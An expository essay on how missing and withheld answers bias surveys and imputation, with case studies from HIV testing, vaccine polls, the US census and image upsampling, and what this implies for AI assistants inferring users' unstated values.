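Some communities contribute little to the text and ratings from which language models learn. Suppose a user says that her father has just been diagnosed with cancer and asks for help writing to his doctor. In some families, relatives expect to hear such news first and decide how much the patient should know, while in others, keeping it from him would be a betrayal. A model that had learned almost entirely from families of the second kind might draft a letter asking the doctor to discuss the prognosis with him. The user's message could be identical in both cases, as the toy chromosome was, so the model couldn't tell from the message that its guess was wrong for her family.

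The model would not learn what her family wants from more data on families of the second kind. If Shi and colleagues' result also holds for values, the extra data could make the model more confident without making it more accurate for her. This is an argument by analogy, and only tests on language models can show how far it holds.

GenomeAsia worked well for Thais even though it included hardly any, which suggests that data from communities with similar customs could help where a developer can't reach the community itself. But the developer would need to check that the communities really are similar. A developer who recruited Nigerian Americans to rate answers might assume that Nigeria was covered, much as a panel full of African Americans seems to cover Africa.

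A few participants from each community would not be enough to represent its values. If one person in ten in a community holds some value, a random group of ten raters has about a 35 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Imputation software can't supply a variant that its panel lacks, but a model's training data might still include a novel or news report that describes the missing value. Even then, the model may be unable to predict when the value matters to the people who hold it.

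## Answers missing because of what they would have said

Researchers can reach everyone in a population and still get a false picture of its views if people who hold a particular view are less willing to discuss it. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they hold some value. Two hundred of them do, but the subject is awkward, so only 30 per cent of those 200 answer, compared with 80 per cent of the other 800.

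| | Answer | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the value | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Don't hold it | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Of the 700 people who answer, 60 (8.6 per cent) hold the value. An imputation method trained on their answers will assign the value to about 26 of the 300 who don't answer, so the completed file will also show 8.6 per cent. But 140 of those 300 (47 per cent) actually hold it, so the answers are missing not at random (MNAR).

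Multiple imputation doesn't solve this, because every completed file draws on the same 700 people's answers. Its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from roughly 6.5 to 10.7 per cent, well below the true 20 per cent. Matching on background traits barely helps. If the 1,000 people came from two groups of 500, and 30 per cent of one group but only 10 per cent of the other held the value, imputing within each group would raise the estimate to just 8.9 per cent, because holders are underrepresented among the people who answered in each group.

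### Why the data can't reveal the problem

The analyst has three numbers: 60 people said yes, 640 said no and 300 said nothing. Very different populations could have produced them.

| True share of holders | Holders who answer | Others who answer | Silent people who hold the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 68% | 0% |
| 8.6% | 70% | 70% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 30% | 80% | 47% |
| 36% | 17% | 100% | 100% |

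Each row fits the data perfectly, so fit gives no reason to choose the third row over the second. Surveying a million people instead of a thousand would only multiply the three numbers.

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (2008) that this holds in general. A model of incomplete data has three parts: how often each pattern of gaps occurs, what people with that pattern did answer, and what they would have said in the gaps. The data provide evidence only about the first two. An analyst can therefore keep those two parts of any MNAR model and replace the third with the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption that people who left gaps would have answered like others whose recorded answers match theirs. The new model fits the data exactly as well as the old one, though it may fill the gaps quite differently.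 Statistical tests that seem to distinguish MNAR from MAR work only by assuming a particular mathematical form for the model.

Molenberghs and colleagues used a survey of 2,074 Slovenians, taken four weeks before their vote on independence from Yugoslavia. Staying at home would count as a no, so the government wanted to know what share of people would both turn out and vote yes. Many respondents answered "don't know". The share was 69.4 per cent if all the doubtful cases were counted as noes and 90.4 per cent if they were counted as yeses. Nine models with different assumptions about the doubtful cases gave estimates from 74.1 to 89.2 per cent.

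The actual result was 88.5 per cent. Estimates that assumed MAR came very close, at 89.2 per cent, or 88.3 when they also used a question about secession. An MNAR model from an earlier analysis gave 78.2 per cent. So MAR can be a good assumption, and a more elaborate model can do worse. Perhaps most of the undecided Slovenians really were undecided. But these estimates could be checked only because a vote followed, and few surveys of people's values have a comparable result to check against.

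### What behaviour leaves open

A developer might try to avoid this problem by observing people's behaviour instead of asking them questions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this leaves a similar gap in inverse reinforcement learning, where a machine infers what a person is trying to achieve from how they behave. Behaviour depends on both what the person wants (the reward function *R*) and how they turn wants into actions (the planner *p*). The machine observes only the behaviour these produce together, *p*(*R*).

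A man who eats meat at every family dinner may want meat and choose well. He may want to avoid meat and choose badly every time, perhaps because he can't face the argument. Or he may have no preference and eat whatever is there. All three accounts predict every dinner correctly. If *p* is how he chooses and *R* is what he wants, the second account reverses the sign of both, and the reversals cancel out: (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). More dinners wouldn't show which account is right, because the proof already assumes that the machine has complete information about what he would do in every possible situation.

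Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a theory, and they argue that choosing the simplest doesn't help here. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so the opposite account of a person's wishes is about as simple as the true one. An account on which he wants nothing is simpler still, because the true one has to include a long, realistic description of human biases. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, and nobody has precisely defined "reasonable", but the language would have to be strange for the inference to work.

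They conclude that a machine needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to their wishes, and that it can't get this assumption from observation alone. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree, so the theorem doesn't make guessing hopeless, but how good a guess is depends on the assumption behind it. The usual assumption, that people mostly choose what they want, will be least accurate for people under pressure to conform.

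### Men who declined an HIV test

HIV surveys are a well-studied case in which whether people respond may depend on what their answer would be. People who know they have the virus may see no point in another test, while those who suspect it may fear that others will find out. *Analyses of Sensitivity to the Missing-at-Random Assumption Using Multiple Imputation* reports that in a 2010 survey of 33,798 Zambian adults, 1,011 refused to disclose the result of an earlier test. Among those of the 1,011 who then took the survey's own test, 36 per cent were positive. The figure was 8.8 per cent for people who had reported a negative result, and works out at about a fifth for everyone who had disclosed a result.

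Some people decline the survey's test as well, so their HIV status remains unknown. Bärnighausen, Bor and colleagues tried to estimate it for an earlier national survey, from 2007, in *Correcting HIV prevalence estimates for survey nonparticipation using Heckman-type selection models* (2011). Of 7,146 eligible Zambian men, 28 per cent had not taken the test. Among those who had, 12 per cent were positive. Imputation from observed traits also put prevalence among all the men at 12 per cent, but a selection model put it at 21 per cent.

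A selection model needs a variable that affects whether people answer but not what their answer would be. Bärnighausen and colleagues mainly used the identity of the interviewer, since some interviewers are more persuasive than others. In the example of the 1,000 people, suppose a better interviewer approaches another 1,000 just like them and gets answers from 80 per cent of the holders and 95 per cent of the others. The observed share rises from 8.6 to 17.4 per cent. Because the two groups are alike, the rise shows that holders are harder to persuade. The model then extends this pattern to people whom neither interviewer could persuade. Among men in Zambia, the model estimated a correlation of −0.75 between having HIV and agreeing to be tested, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.94 to −0.18. It found no such correlation among women.

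Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, repeated the analysis and got 20.1 per cent for men. They used the same survey and the same assumption about interviewers, so their result confirms only the calculation. Geneletti, Mason and Best (2011), in *Adjusting for selection effects in epidemiologic studies*, had already objected that the estimated correlation depends entirely on that assumption and on the mathematical form of the model. For instance, if survey managers sent their best interviewers to the areas with the most HIV, the estimated correlation could reflect differences between areas rather than reluctance to be tested.

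Some of the original team later revised the estimate. McGovern, Bärnighausen and colleagues (2015), in *Using interviewer random effects to remove selection bias from HIV prevalence estimates*, note that the first model implied that 53 per cent of the men who refused had HIV. The first model had also grouped together interviewers who saw few people, and its confidence intervals were too narrow. Their new model gave 16.3 per cent for all men, with an interval from 11.0 to 18.4. That includes the 12.1 per cent found among men who took the test, so the revised analysis can't rule out that refusal made no difference. But *On the assumption of bivariate normality in selection models* still found 21 per cent after trying several forms of dependence between HIV and consent.

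Palma, Marra and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting for selection bias in HIV prevalence estimates*, applied newer selection models to surveys from 2015 to 2018 in seven African countries. These are their estimates of HIV prevalence among men in four of them:

| Country | Men tested | Tested men with HIV | Multiple imputation | Selection model | Worst-case range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 92% | 4.7% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.4–12.1% |
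| Tanzania | 84% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 2.7–20.1% |
| Lesotho | 77% | 19.7% | 19.1% | 24.3% | 14.9–39.1% |
| Zambia | 71% | 8.8% | 14.2% | 9.7% | 6.2–35.7% |

The correction was proportionally largest in Tanzania, where it implied that about a third of the men who refused had HIV. But some versions of the model put the Tanzanian figure at only 4 to 5 per cent. In Zambia, the selection model now barely changed the estimate, while multiple imputation raised it a good deal.

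Refusal sometimes makes little difference to estimates of prevalence. McGovern and colleagues estimated that 1.4 per cent of Ghanaian men had HIV, slightly less than the 1.6 per cent found among those tested. Clark and Houle point to Lesotho, where the share of men tested rose from 71 to 88 per cent between two surveys five years apart, while measured prevalence stayed at 19 per cent. If many of the earlier refusers had been hiding an infection, measured prevalence should have risen, unless true prevalence fell at the same time. The evidence from Zambia as a whole makes it likely that men with HIV avoided the test in 2007, but it does not make it likely that the true figure was as high as 21 per cent.

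### Surveys that overstated vaccination

In early 2021, several large surveys asked Americans whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of them with official counts of first doses.

| Survey | Usual number of respondents | Recruited through | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
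|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Facebook | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Text messages and email | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Post, for a standing panel | 4 points |

The smallest survey was the most accurate, and its 95 per cent intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The two large surveys had tiny margins of error around the wrong number. Bradley and colleagues explain this with a formula from the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, who is one of them:

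error = *c* × √[(*N* − *n*) / *n*] × σ.

Here *N* is the size of the population and *n* is the number who answer. The standard deviation σ measures how much people differ on the question, and *c* is the correlation, across the whole population, between a person's true answer and whether the survey records it. Random sampling keeps *c* close to zero. When people decide for themselves whether to answer, *c* depends on their behaviour and doesn't shrink as the population grows.

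In the example of the 1,000 people, *c* is −0.44, the square root is 0.65 and σ is 0.4. Their product is an error of −11.4 percentage points, the gap between 20% and 8.6%. If a million people behaved the same way, 700,000 would answer and the error would be just as large. A random sample of 12 people, all of whom answered, would typically be about as accurate.

Even a very weak correlation between answering a survey and the answer itself can ruin the estimate when the survey reaches only a small fraction of the population. Delphi-Facebook had 250,000 weekly respondents from a population of about 255 million adults, so the square root of the ratio of adults to respondents was about 32. At that ratio, a correlation of roughly 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering produces an error of 17 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the survey's estimate was no more accurate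 than one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

Statisticians usually correct such samples by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Delphi-Facebook had too few people without a college degree and did not weight for education. The Census survey weighted for both education and race but still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. Respondents must therefore have differed from other people of the same education and race, perhaps in their politics or in how rural an area they lived in. An unrecorded trait that makes people more likely both to get vaccinated and to fill in surveys can produce this bias just as easily as vaccination itself affecting who answers.

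Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Delphi-Facebook survey, defend it in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but say that they designed it to track changes and compare places, and that Meng's formula doesn't measure how well it did those things. They also point out that some respondents may have misreported their vaccination status, in which case *c* reflects those errors as well as who answered. By early May the survey ranked the states well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 with official figures. A random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match its rankings that summer.

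That is a fair defence for some uses. If reluctance to answer stays about the same, a biased record can still show which way opinion is moving. When the true share in the example rises from 20 to 30 per cent, the observed share rises from 8.6 to 13.8 per cent, so the direction is right but the change looks about half as big. But nobody can assume that reluctance stays the same, and both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising. A correct ranking also does little to help a model estimate how common a value is.

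Surveys in India and Germany had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that an Indian survey of about 25,000 people overstated vaccination by 37 points on average, compared with 14 points for a survey of about 2,700. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 24 of 34 German surveys significantly overestimated vaccination among adults under 60, and five significantly underestimated it. Small surveys can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized American surveys, and two missed the official figure.

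### Why people hide their values

People have more reason to stay silent on questions about values than on most other questions. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. He argues that it can reinforce itself, because each person who keeps quiet about a view makes it look rarer and therefore riskier for the next person to voice. Kuran used this to explain why the collapse of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 surprised almost everyone, including many who had privately wished for it.

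Some people who hide a view skip the question, and others give a false answer. If all 140 people in the example who held the view but skipped the question had said no instead, the survey would have had fewer gaps and looked better, but the observed share would have dropped from 8.6 to 7.1 per cent. Imputation can't correct false answers, because it only fills in missing ones.

List experiments can estimate how many people hold a view they might hide, without exposing any of them. Researchers randomly split respondents in half. One half sees a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other sees the same list plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many of the statements are true of them. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.3, about 20 per cent of people hold the sensitive view.

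This privacy makes the estimates very noisy. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so it could hardly distinguish 20 per cent from 8.6 per cent. If only 1 per cent of people held a value, measuring that share with a standard error of half a point would take about 160,000 respondents. Even then, the result would be only a total and would not identify who holds the value.

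The gaps that list experiments have found vary in size. *How Many Atheists Are There?* (2018), by Will Gervais and Maxine Najle, put the share of American adults who don't believe in God at 26 per cent, with wide uncertainty, when telephone polls had suggested 3 to 11 per cent. *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017), by Timothy Frye and colleagues, found a smaller gap. Its list experiments put the Russian president's support at about 80 per cent, within ten points of what people said when asked directly, although the researchers had suspected that Russians might be afraid to criticise him. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020), by Graeme Blair, Alexander Coppock and Margaret Moor, combined three decades of list experiments and found that the bias in direct questions was typically below ten points and close to zero on some subjects.

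So people don't hide most views from pollsters to any great extent. But a ten-point gap can matter a lot for minority values. If 80 per cent of people support a leader and 88 per cent say they do, the poll is roughly right about the majority but misses two-fifths of the people who don't support him.

### Bounds, shifted guesses and follow-up

The most cautious response is to calculate the lowest and highest shares possible. The value's share is 60 in 1,000, or 6 per cent, if none of the 300 people who didn't answer hold it, and 360 in 1,000, or 36 per cent, if all of them do. The width of this range always equals the share of people who didn't answer, however many took part, and the true figure must lie inside it as long as the recorded answers are honest. The range for Zambian men in Palma and colleagues' study, 6.2 to 35.7 per cent, happens to be almost the same.

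A range that wide is often too vague to act on, but one modest assumption can narrow it. If people who hold the view are no more willing to answer than others, their true share must be at least the observed 8.6 per cent. This assumption is plausible for most stigmatised views, though the Ghanaian estimate shows that it can be wrong.

Sensitivity analysis tests how different the people who didn't answer would have to be from those who did before a conclusion changed. In one common version, delta adjustment, the analyst imputes the missing answers as usual and then shifts them by a fixed amount. For a yes-or-no question, the shift usually applies to the odds, which are the number of yes answers for each no.

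| Odds among silent people, relative to those who answered | Silent people who hold the value | Estimated share overall |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 2 times | 16% | 10.7% |
| 4 times | 27% | 14.2% |
| 9.3 times (the truth) | 47% | 20.0% |
| 20 times | 65% | 25.6% |

Suppose a company will offer users an option only if at least 10 per cent of them hold the value. The observed 8.6 per cent is below that threshold. But the decision would change if just 13 per cent of the people who did not answer held the value, a small difference from those who did, so the company should not rely on the survey. If the threshold were 40 per cent, it could safely decide against the option, because even if everyone who did not answer held the value, the total would be only 36 per cent.

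Geneletti and colleagues argue that every correction for non-response is really a sensitivity analysis, because it shows what follows from one set of untestable assumptions. They want researchers to report results under several sets. Few seem to have done so in HIV research. *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* cites a review of 57 randomised trials that measured HIV status, in which 26 per cent of the data were missing on average. Researchers did not state their assumptions about non-response for any of the trials.

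Only new information can show which assumption is right. Researchers usually get it by picking a random sample of the people who didn't answer and trying hard to reach them, with repeat visits, payment or a more private way to answer. If the researchers in the example chose 60 of the 300 and all 60 answered, about 28 would turn out to hold the value. Applying that rate to all 300 would bring the estimate to 20 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points. These 60 answers would improve the estimate more than any number of extra answers from the kind of people who had already replied.

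In practice, some of the 60 would refuse again. If the holders among them were as reluctant to answer as before, 34 would answer and the estimate would rise only to 13 per cent. The worst-case range would still shrink from 6–36 per cent to roughly 10–23 per cent, ignoring chance variation in who was picked.

All three methods depend on knowing how many people stayed silent. Survey researchers can count blank answers, but the public writing that language models learn from contains no trace of people who chose not to write, so nobody can calculate even the worst case from it. But developers who pay people to compare a model's answers can record who skipped the comparisons about religion, sex or politics, and then offer a random sample of those people a more private way to respond.

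## Filling in the most likely answer and leaving out the group

Imputation can erase a minority even when the reference data describe the population perfectly and people skip questions by chance. In the earlier example of 100 people who skipped a yes-or-no question, filling in the most likely answer gave everyone a "yes" and was wrong about 30 people. Random draws kept the split at about 70 to 30 but were wrong about 42 people.

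No cleverer rule can avoid this trade-off. Because the method can't tell these people apart, it can only choose what share of them, *t*, will get a "no". The share of correct answers is then

0.7(1 − *t*) + 0.3*t* = 0.7 − 0.4*t*.

If 30 per cent of people would say no to a question, a model that guesses without knowing who they are is right most often when it never guesses no, but it matches the population's split only when it guesses no 30 per cent of the time. It can do both only if the context reveals who would say no. For a value that 1 per cent of people hold, random draws at that rate are wrong about 2 per cent of the time, while assuming that nobody holds it is wrong 1 per cent of the time.

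Choosing the most likely answer separately for each group can also exaggerate the difference between groups. If 45 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of another would say no, every imputed answer will be yes in the first group and no in the second.

### How the US census recorded same-sex couples

The US Census Bureau applied a rule of this kind to same-sex couples in the 1990 census. The form asked for each person's sex and relationship to the householder, usually the person filling it in. Some householders reported a husband or wife of their own sex. *The Measurement of Same-Sex Unmarried Partner Couples in the 2000 U.S. Census* (Black, Gates and colleagues, 2007) explains that the Bureau treated this as a contradiction and in most cases changed the spouse's sex, so the pair was counted as an opposite-sex married couple. The Bureau accepted same-sex couples who had ticked "unmarried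 partner", but its rule probably still undercounted gay and lesbian couples.

In 2000 the Bureau instead kept the reported sex and changed "husband/wife" to "unmarried partner". O'Connell and Lofquist (2009), in *Counting Same-sex Couples*, give two main reasons. People report their sex more reliably than almost anything else on the form, and the Defense of Marriage Act of 1996 stopped federal agencies from recognising same-sex marriages. Of the 594,000 same-sex couples in the published count, 253,000 (43 per cent) had described themselves as spouses.

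The couples now appeared in the data, but without the answer they had given. Fields and Clark had already warned in *Unbinding the Ties* (1999) that the Bureau's editing merged different kinds of couple. Outsiders couldn't separate them again. O'Connell and Gooding report in *Editing Unmarried Couples in Census Bureau Data* that the public files omitted the original answers and labelled the altered ones "Not allocated", the same label used for answers the Bureau had left alone.

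The new rule also let in the opposite error. If one partner in an opposite-sex marriage ticked the wrong box for sex, the pair now counted as a same-sex couple. Black and colleagues estimated that over 40 per cent of the same-sex couples in the 2000 data were probably misclassified in this way. Their main clue was how many of the couples lived with children:

| Source | Male couples with children | Female couples with children |
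|---|---|---|
| 2000 census, all same-sex couples | 23% | 35% |
| 2000 census, couples who had probably ticked "unmarried partner" | 8% | 20% |
| Current Population Survey, 2000 | 9% | 19% |

In the Current Population Survey, a computer prompted interviewers to ask again when two spouses seemed to be of the same sex. The survey reached only about 200 same-sex couples, but its figures for them are close to those for the census couples whose answers the Bureau had probably not changed. The misclassified couples had therefore altered the apparent characteristics of same-sex couples in the census, as well as their number.

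O'Connell and Gooding replied that not every reported same-sex spouse could be a mistake, because the American Community Survey, which checked some answers, had found about as many same-sex couples as the census. But that survey had a similar problem. *Same-sex Couple Household Statistics from the 2010 Census* (O'Connell and Feliz, 2011) reports that the survey's estimate of same-sex spouses fell from 341,000 in 2007 to about 150,000 in 2008, after the Bureau improved the form and the processing.

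The error returned in the 2010 census, partly because interviewers visiting households that hadn't replied used a grid-shaped form that made slips more likely. The census counted 902,000 same-sex couples, which O'Connell and Feliz reduced to 646,000. They estimated that 62 per cent of the couples recorded as same-sex spouses were really opposite-sex, compared with 7 per cent of those recorded as same-sex unmarried partners. There were about 55 million opposite-sex married couples, so one slip per thousand couples would create 55,000 false same-sex couples. The Bureau found the slips by looking for first names that clashed with the recorded sex. Its *Estimating the size of a small population* (2011) gives the example of a Harold recorded as female.

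If the Bureau had applied its 1990 rule to these records, it would have been correct for 62 per cent of the couples who appeared to be same-sex spouses. But it would have counted none of the roughly 132,000 couples who really were. Accepting every record at face value kept those couples but mixed them with a larger number of errors.

A model that guesses rare values more freely to avoid erasure could make the second error. Suppose 1 per cent of users hold a value, and the model identifies all of them but also wrongly attributes the value to 1 per cent of everyone else. About half the users it identifies will not hold the value.

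The Bureau got better data by asking people directly. In 2010, American Community Survey interviewers, whose computers prompted them to confirm such answers, recorded 0.3 per cent of households as same-sex couples, compared with 0.9 per cent on the census's paper follow-up forms. According to Census Reporter, a website that explains census data, the survey now offers "same-sex husband/wife/spouse" as a separate answer.

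### A blurred photograph of Barack Obama

In June 2020, users gave the image tool PULSE a heavily pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, and it returned a sharp picture of a white man. Sachit Menon and colleagues at Duke University had introduced the tool that year in *PULSE: Self-Supervised Photo Upsampling via Latent Space Exploration of Generative Models*. Many different sharp faces become the same image when shrunk to a few pixels. PULSE searched the faces that an image generator could produce until it found one that matched the pixelated picture when shrunk. Its developers acknowledged that it produced white faces much more often than faces of people of colour, and said the generator had probably picked up this bias from its training photographs.

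More representative photographs would help, but a tool that always chose the most likely face could still favour the majority. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Ajil Jalal and colleagues, 2021) sets out what a fair reconstruction might mean. Suppose photographs of 100 people, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, all shrink to the same image.

| How the tool chooses a group | A restored as A | B restored as B | Split in the output |
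|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely group every time | 100% | 0% | 100 to 0 |
| Random draw at the true rates | 80% | 20% | 80 to 20 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 50 to 50 |

One of their definitions, representation demographic parity, requires the tool to restore members of every group correctly at the same rate. Of these three methods, only the coin toss does so, and it makes group B look far larger than it is. Another definition, proportional representation, requires each group to be as common in the output as in the population, which only the random draw achieves. When the image contains no information about who someone is and the groups differ in size, no method can meet both requirements.

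Equal treatment under the first definition also depends on how we draw the groups. If we count B as two groups of ten, the tool must restore each of the three groups correctly a third of the time, and the two small groups then make up two-thirds of the output. Jalal and colleagues ask whether South and East Asians should count as one group or two, and argue that questions like this have no correct answer.

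They therefore proposed conditional proportional representation, which applies the proportional test to each blurred image separately. Among the faces the tool produces from a given image, each group must be as common as it is among the real people whose photographs would shrink to that image. They showed that a tool can meet this standard for every possible grouping at once, without anyone listing the groups. It does so by posterior sampling, drawing faces that fit the image in proportion to how probable each one is.

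That is a strong argument for sampling when the aim is to represent a population, but a much weaker one when the aim is to get the person in the photograph right. In the example, the random draws assign about 16 members of each group to the other, which is a fifth of A but four-fifths of B. An assistant that sampled its users' values would likewise misjudge most people who hold a minority value, unless it asked them. Sampling also needs accurate probabilities, so a generator trained on few Black faces would still produce too few.

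### How leaving out the group shrinks a real difference

Random draws preserve a relationship only if the imputation method accounts for it. Suppose a small group makes up 5 per cent of the population, and half its members hold some value, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Inside and outside the group, 30 per cent of people skip the question by chance. An analyst fills the gaps with answers drawn at random from all respondents, 12 per cent of whom hold the value.

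In the completed file, the small group's share is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 12 = 38.6 per cent, and everyone else's is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 12 = 10.6 per cent. The gap has shrunk from 40 points to 28. In general, if a share *m* of answers is missing in both groups and all the fills come from the same pool, a true gap *D* becomes

(1 − *m*)*D*.

The pool's average adds the same amount to both groups, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. The error is still much larger for the small group, whose share dropped by more than 11 points while everyone else's rose by less than one.

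This can get worse when the small group skips the question more often than everyone else. If half the small group and a fifth of everyone else had skipped it, only about 22 per cent of all answers would be missing, but the measured gap between the groups would fall to about 20 points, half its true size.

The best-documented case concerns the wages of American union members. The Current Population Survey fills in missing earnings with those of a similar worker. Hirsch and Schumacher (2004), in *Match Bias in Wage Gap Estimates Due to Earnings Imputation*, found that about 30 per cent of workers had imputed earnings, and that imputation reduced recent estimates of the union wage gap by about 5 percentage points. According to Hirsch (2003), in *Reconsidering Union Wage Effects*, the procedure sorted workers into 14,976 cells by schooling, age, occupation, hours, sex and whether they received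 tips, commissions or overtime, but ignored union membership. Most union members who withheld their earnings were therefore given a non-member's.

For private-sector workers in 2001, the uncorrected gap was 0.13 log points, meaning union members earned about 14 per cent more than similar non-members. Correcting for the imputation raised it to 0.18, or about 20 per cent. The formula predicts nearly the same shrinkage, since 0.7 × 0.18 is about 0.13.

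The error also distorted the estimated trend in the union wage gap. Survey files for 1973 to 1978 left missing earnings blank, while later files included imputed ones. Estimates of the gap fell sharply after 1978, which puzzled economists, but Hirsch attributes much of the fall to the change in the files. As more people withheld their earnings in later years, the bias grew and made the gap seem to shrink faster than it did.

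Bollinger, Hirsch and colleagues point out in *Using Matched Household and Administrative Data to Measure Response Bias in Earnings* that the bias occurs even when earnings are missing completely at random (MCAR), so it doesn't depend on people withholding their earnings for reasons connected with pay. Researchers can largely remove it by leaving out the imputed earnings or by redoing the imputation with every variable in their analysis. Both remedies require knowing which earnings are imputed, and the survey's files had no valid markers for 1994 and most of 1995.

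Xiao-Li Meng, the statistician behind the survey-error formula in the previous section, called this kind of mismatch "uncongeniality" in *Multiple-Imputation Inferences with Uncongenial Sources of Input* (1994). Imputation and analysis are uncongenial when no single statistical model would justify both. In the wage data, the imputation assumed that union members earned the same as non-members in the same cell, and the economists then used the data to test whether they did. Multiple imputation wouldn't have exposed the problem, because every completed file would have been filled in under the same assumption. Meng recommended that imputers include any variables that later analysts are likely to need. Uncongeniality can also make results more precise, when the imputer correctly uses more information than the analyst does.

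A company could make the same mistake by filling in users' unstated preferences from its whole customer base and then using the completed profiles to study whether communities want different things. The communities would look more alike than they are. Language models that stand in for survey respondents may also understate group differences.

### Imputing within each group

One remedy is to fill each group's gaps using its own members' answers. Jeong, Wang and Calmon (2022), in *Fairness without Imputation*, show why this can help. Suppose people rate how much privacy matters to them from 0 to 10. The majority's average is 4, the minority's is 8, and 80 per cent of the missing ratings belong to the majority. If one number must fill every gap, 4.8 gives the smallest average squared error, but it is 0.8 from the majority's average and 3.2 from the minority's. Filling in 4 for the majority and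 8 for the minority removes that disparity, provided people in each group skip the question by chance.

Including the group in the imputation can preserve differences only between the groups as they are defined. Bollinger and Hirsch (2006), in *Match Bias from Earnings Imputation in the Current Population Survey*, found that matching workers on broad bands of schooling flattened earnings differences within each band and created artificial jumps between bands. Matching on "Asian" could likewise preserve the difference between Asians and everyone else while blurring differences between South and East Asians.

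Imputing within groups can also backfire when people's views affect whether they answer. Suppose 80 per cent of a religious community's respondents support a rule, compared with 30 per cent of all respondents. Dissenters in the community prefer to keep quiet, so only 40 per cent of its silent members support the rule. Using the community's figure for these members overestimates their support by 40 points, while using the overall figure underestimates it by 10. An assistant that attributed the community's stated view to a silent member would often override a dissenter.

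Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, prove a general rule for filling gaps with averages. Filling a group's gaps with its own average instead of everyone's increases the error for that group whenever its missing values are, on average, closer to everyone's recorded average than to the group's. Nobody can check this condition from the recorded data, because it depends on the missing values.

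One simulation included 100,000 majority patients and 1,000 minority patients. Filling gaps with each group's own average gave the minority more accurate values when the gaps came from poor access to care or depended on another recorded measurement. The values were less accurate when the gaps depended on the missing measurement itself, as when doctors order a test only if they expect a particular result.

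The choice also mattered in the records of 36,296 intensive-care patients. Jeanselme and colleagues filled in missing laboratory results and trained a model to predict which patients would die soon, assuming that the 30 per cent with the highest predicted risk would get priority care. Overall accuracy was almost the same whether they filled the gaps with averages for all patients or with separate averages for Black and non-Black patients. But with separate averages, the model failed to prioritise a larger share of the Black patients who died than of the non-Black patients who died. With averages for all patients, the gap was smaller, and the model missed a larger share of the non-Black patients who died. Jeanselme and colleagues recommend testing several methods and reporting how the results for each group change.

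Some evidence suggests that the reason for the gaps matters less. Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2026), in *The Influence of Missing Data Mechanisms and Simple Missing Data Handling Techniques*, removed values from three public datasets on credit, criminal justice and income. Whether the values were missing at random (MAR) or not at random (MNAR) made no significant difference to the fairness of predictions, and deleting incomplete records was on average fairer than filling them in. But they measured fairness by comparing how often a model gave each group favourable predictions or made certain errors about it. They did not test whether the filled-in values were true, or try imputing values separately for each group. An assistant can't use deletion anyway, because the person with the incomplete record is the one asking for help.

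## How AI assistants guess what users leave unsaid

A survey analyst usually has to fill a gap without the respondent's help, but an AI assistant can ask the user what she wants. Each question takes time, though, and saving time is often why she left things out. People also tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, as Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026). Something obvious in a small community may not be obvious elsewhere. A user whose friends and family never drink might ask for a dinner-party menu without thinking to rule out wine in the sauce.

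### When a question is worth asking

In *When to Ask a Question*, Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) work out when an assistant should ask and when it should guess. In one of their examples, a visitor wants an itinerary for a city she doesn't know. Some visitors prefer museums and historic sites, while others prefer restaurants and cafés. She may not know which type she is, but she can say which of two specific places she would rather visit.

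The model gives each user *n* yes-or-no preferences. A share α of users start with every preference set one way, and everyone else starts with every preference set the opposite way. Each preference then flips with probability *p*, which is less than one half, so a museum lover may still want to visit one café. The assistant has exact figures for α and *p*, but it can't tell which type of user it is serving. It asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

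*U* = *n* − *k* − *B*,

where *B* is the number of wrong guesses. Answering a question therefore costs her as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose the itinerary has six stops, nine visitors in ten want museums, and nobody's preferences flip (*p* = 0). One answer then reveals everything else the visitor wants.

| | Each of nine museum lovers | One café lover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
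| Ask one question | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

Asking raises the café lover's score by five points but lowers each museum lover's score by one, so the average falls. An assistant that maximises the average will never ask, and it will get all six stops wrong for every café lover.

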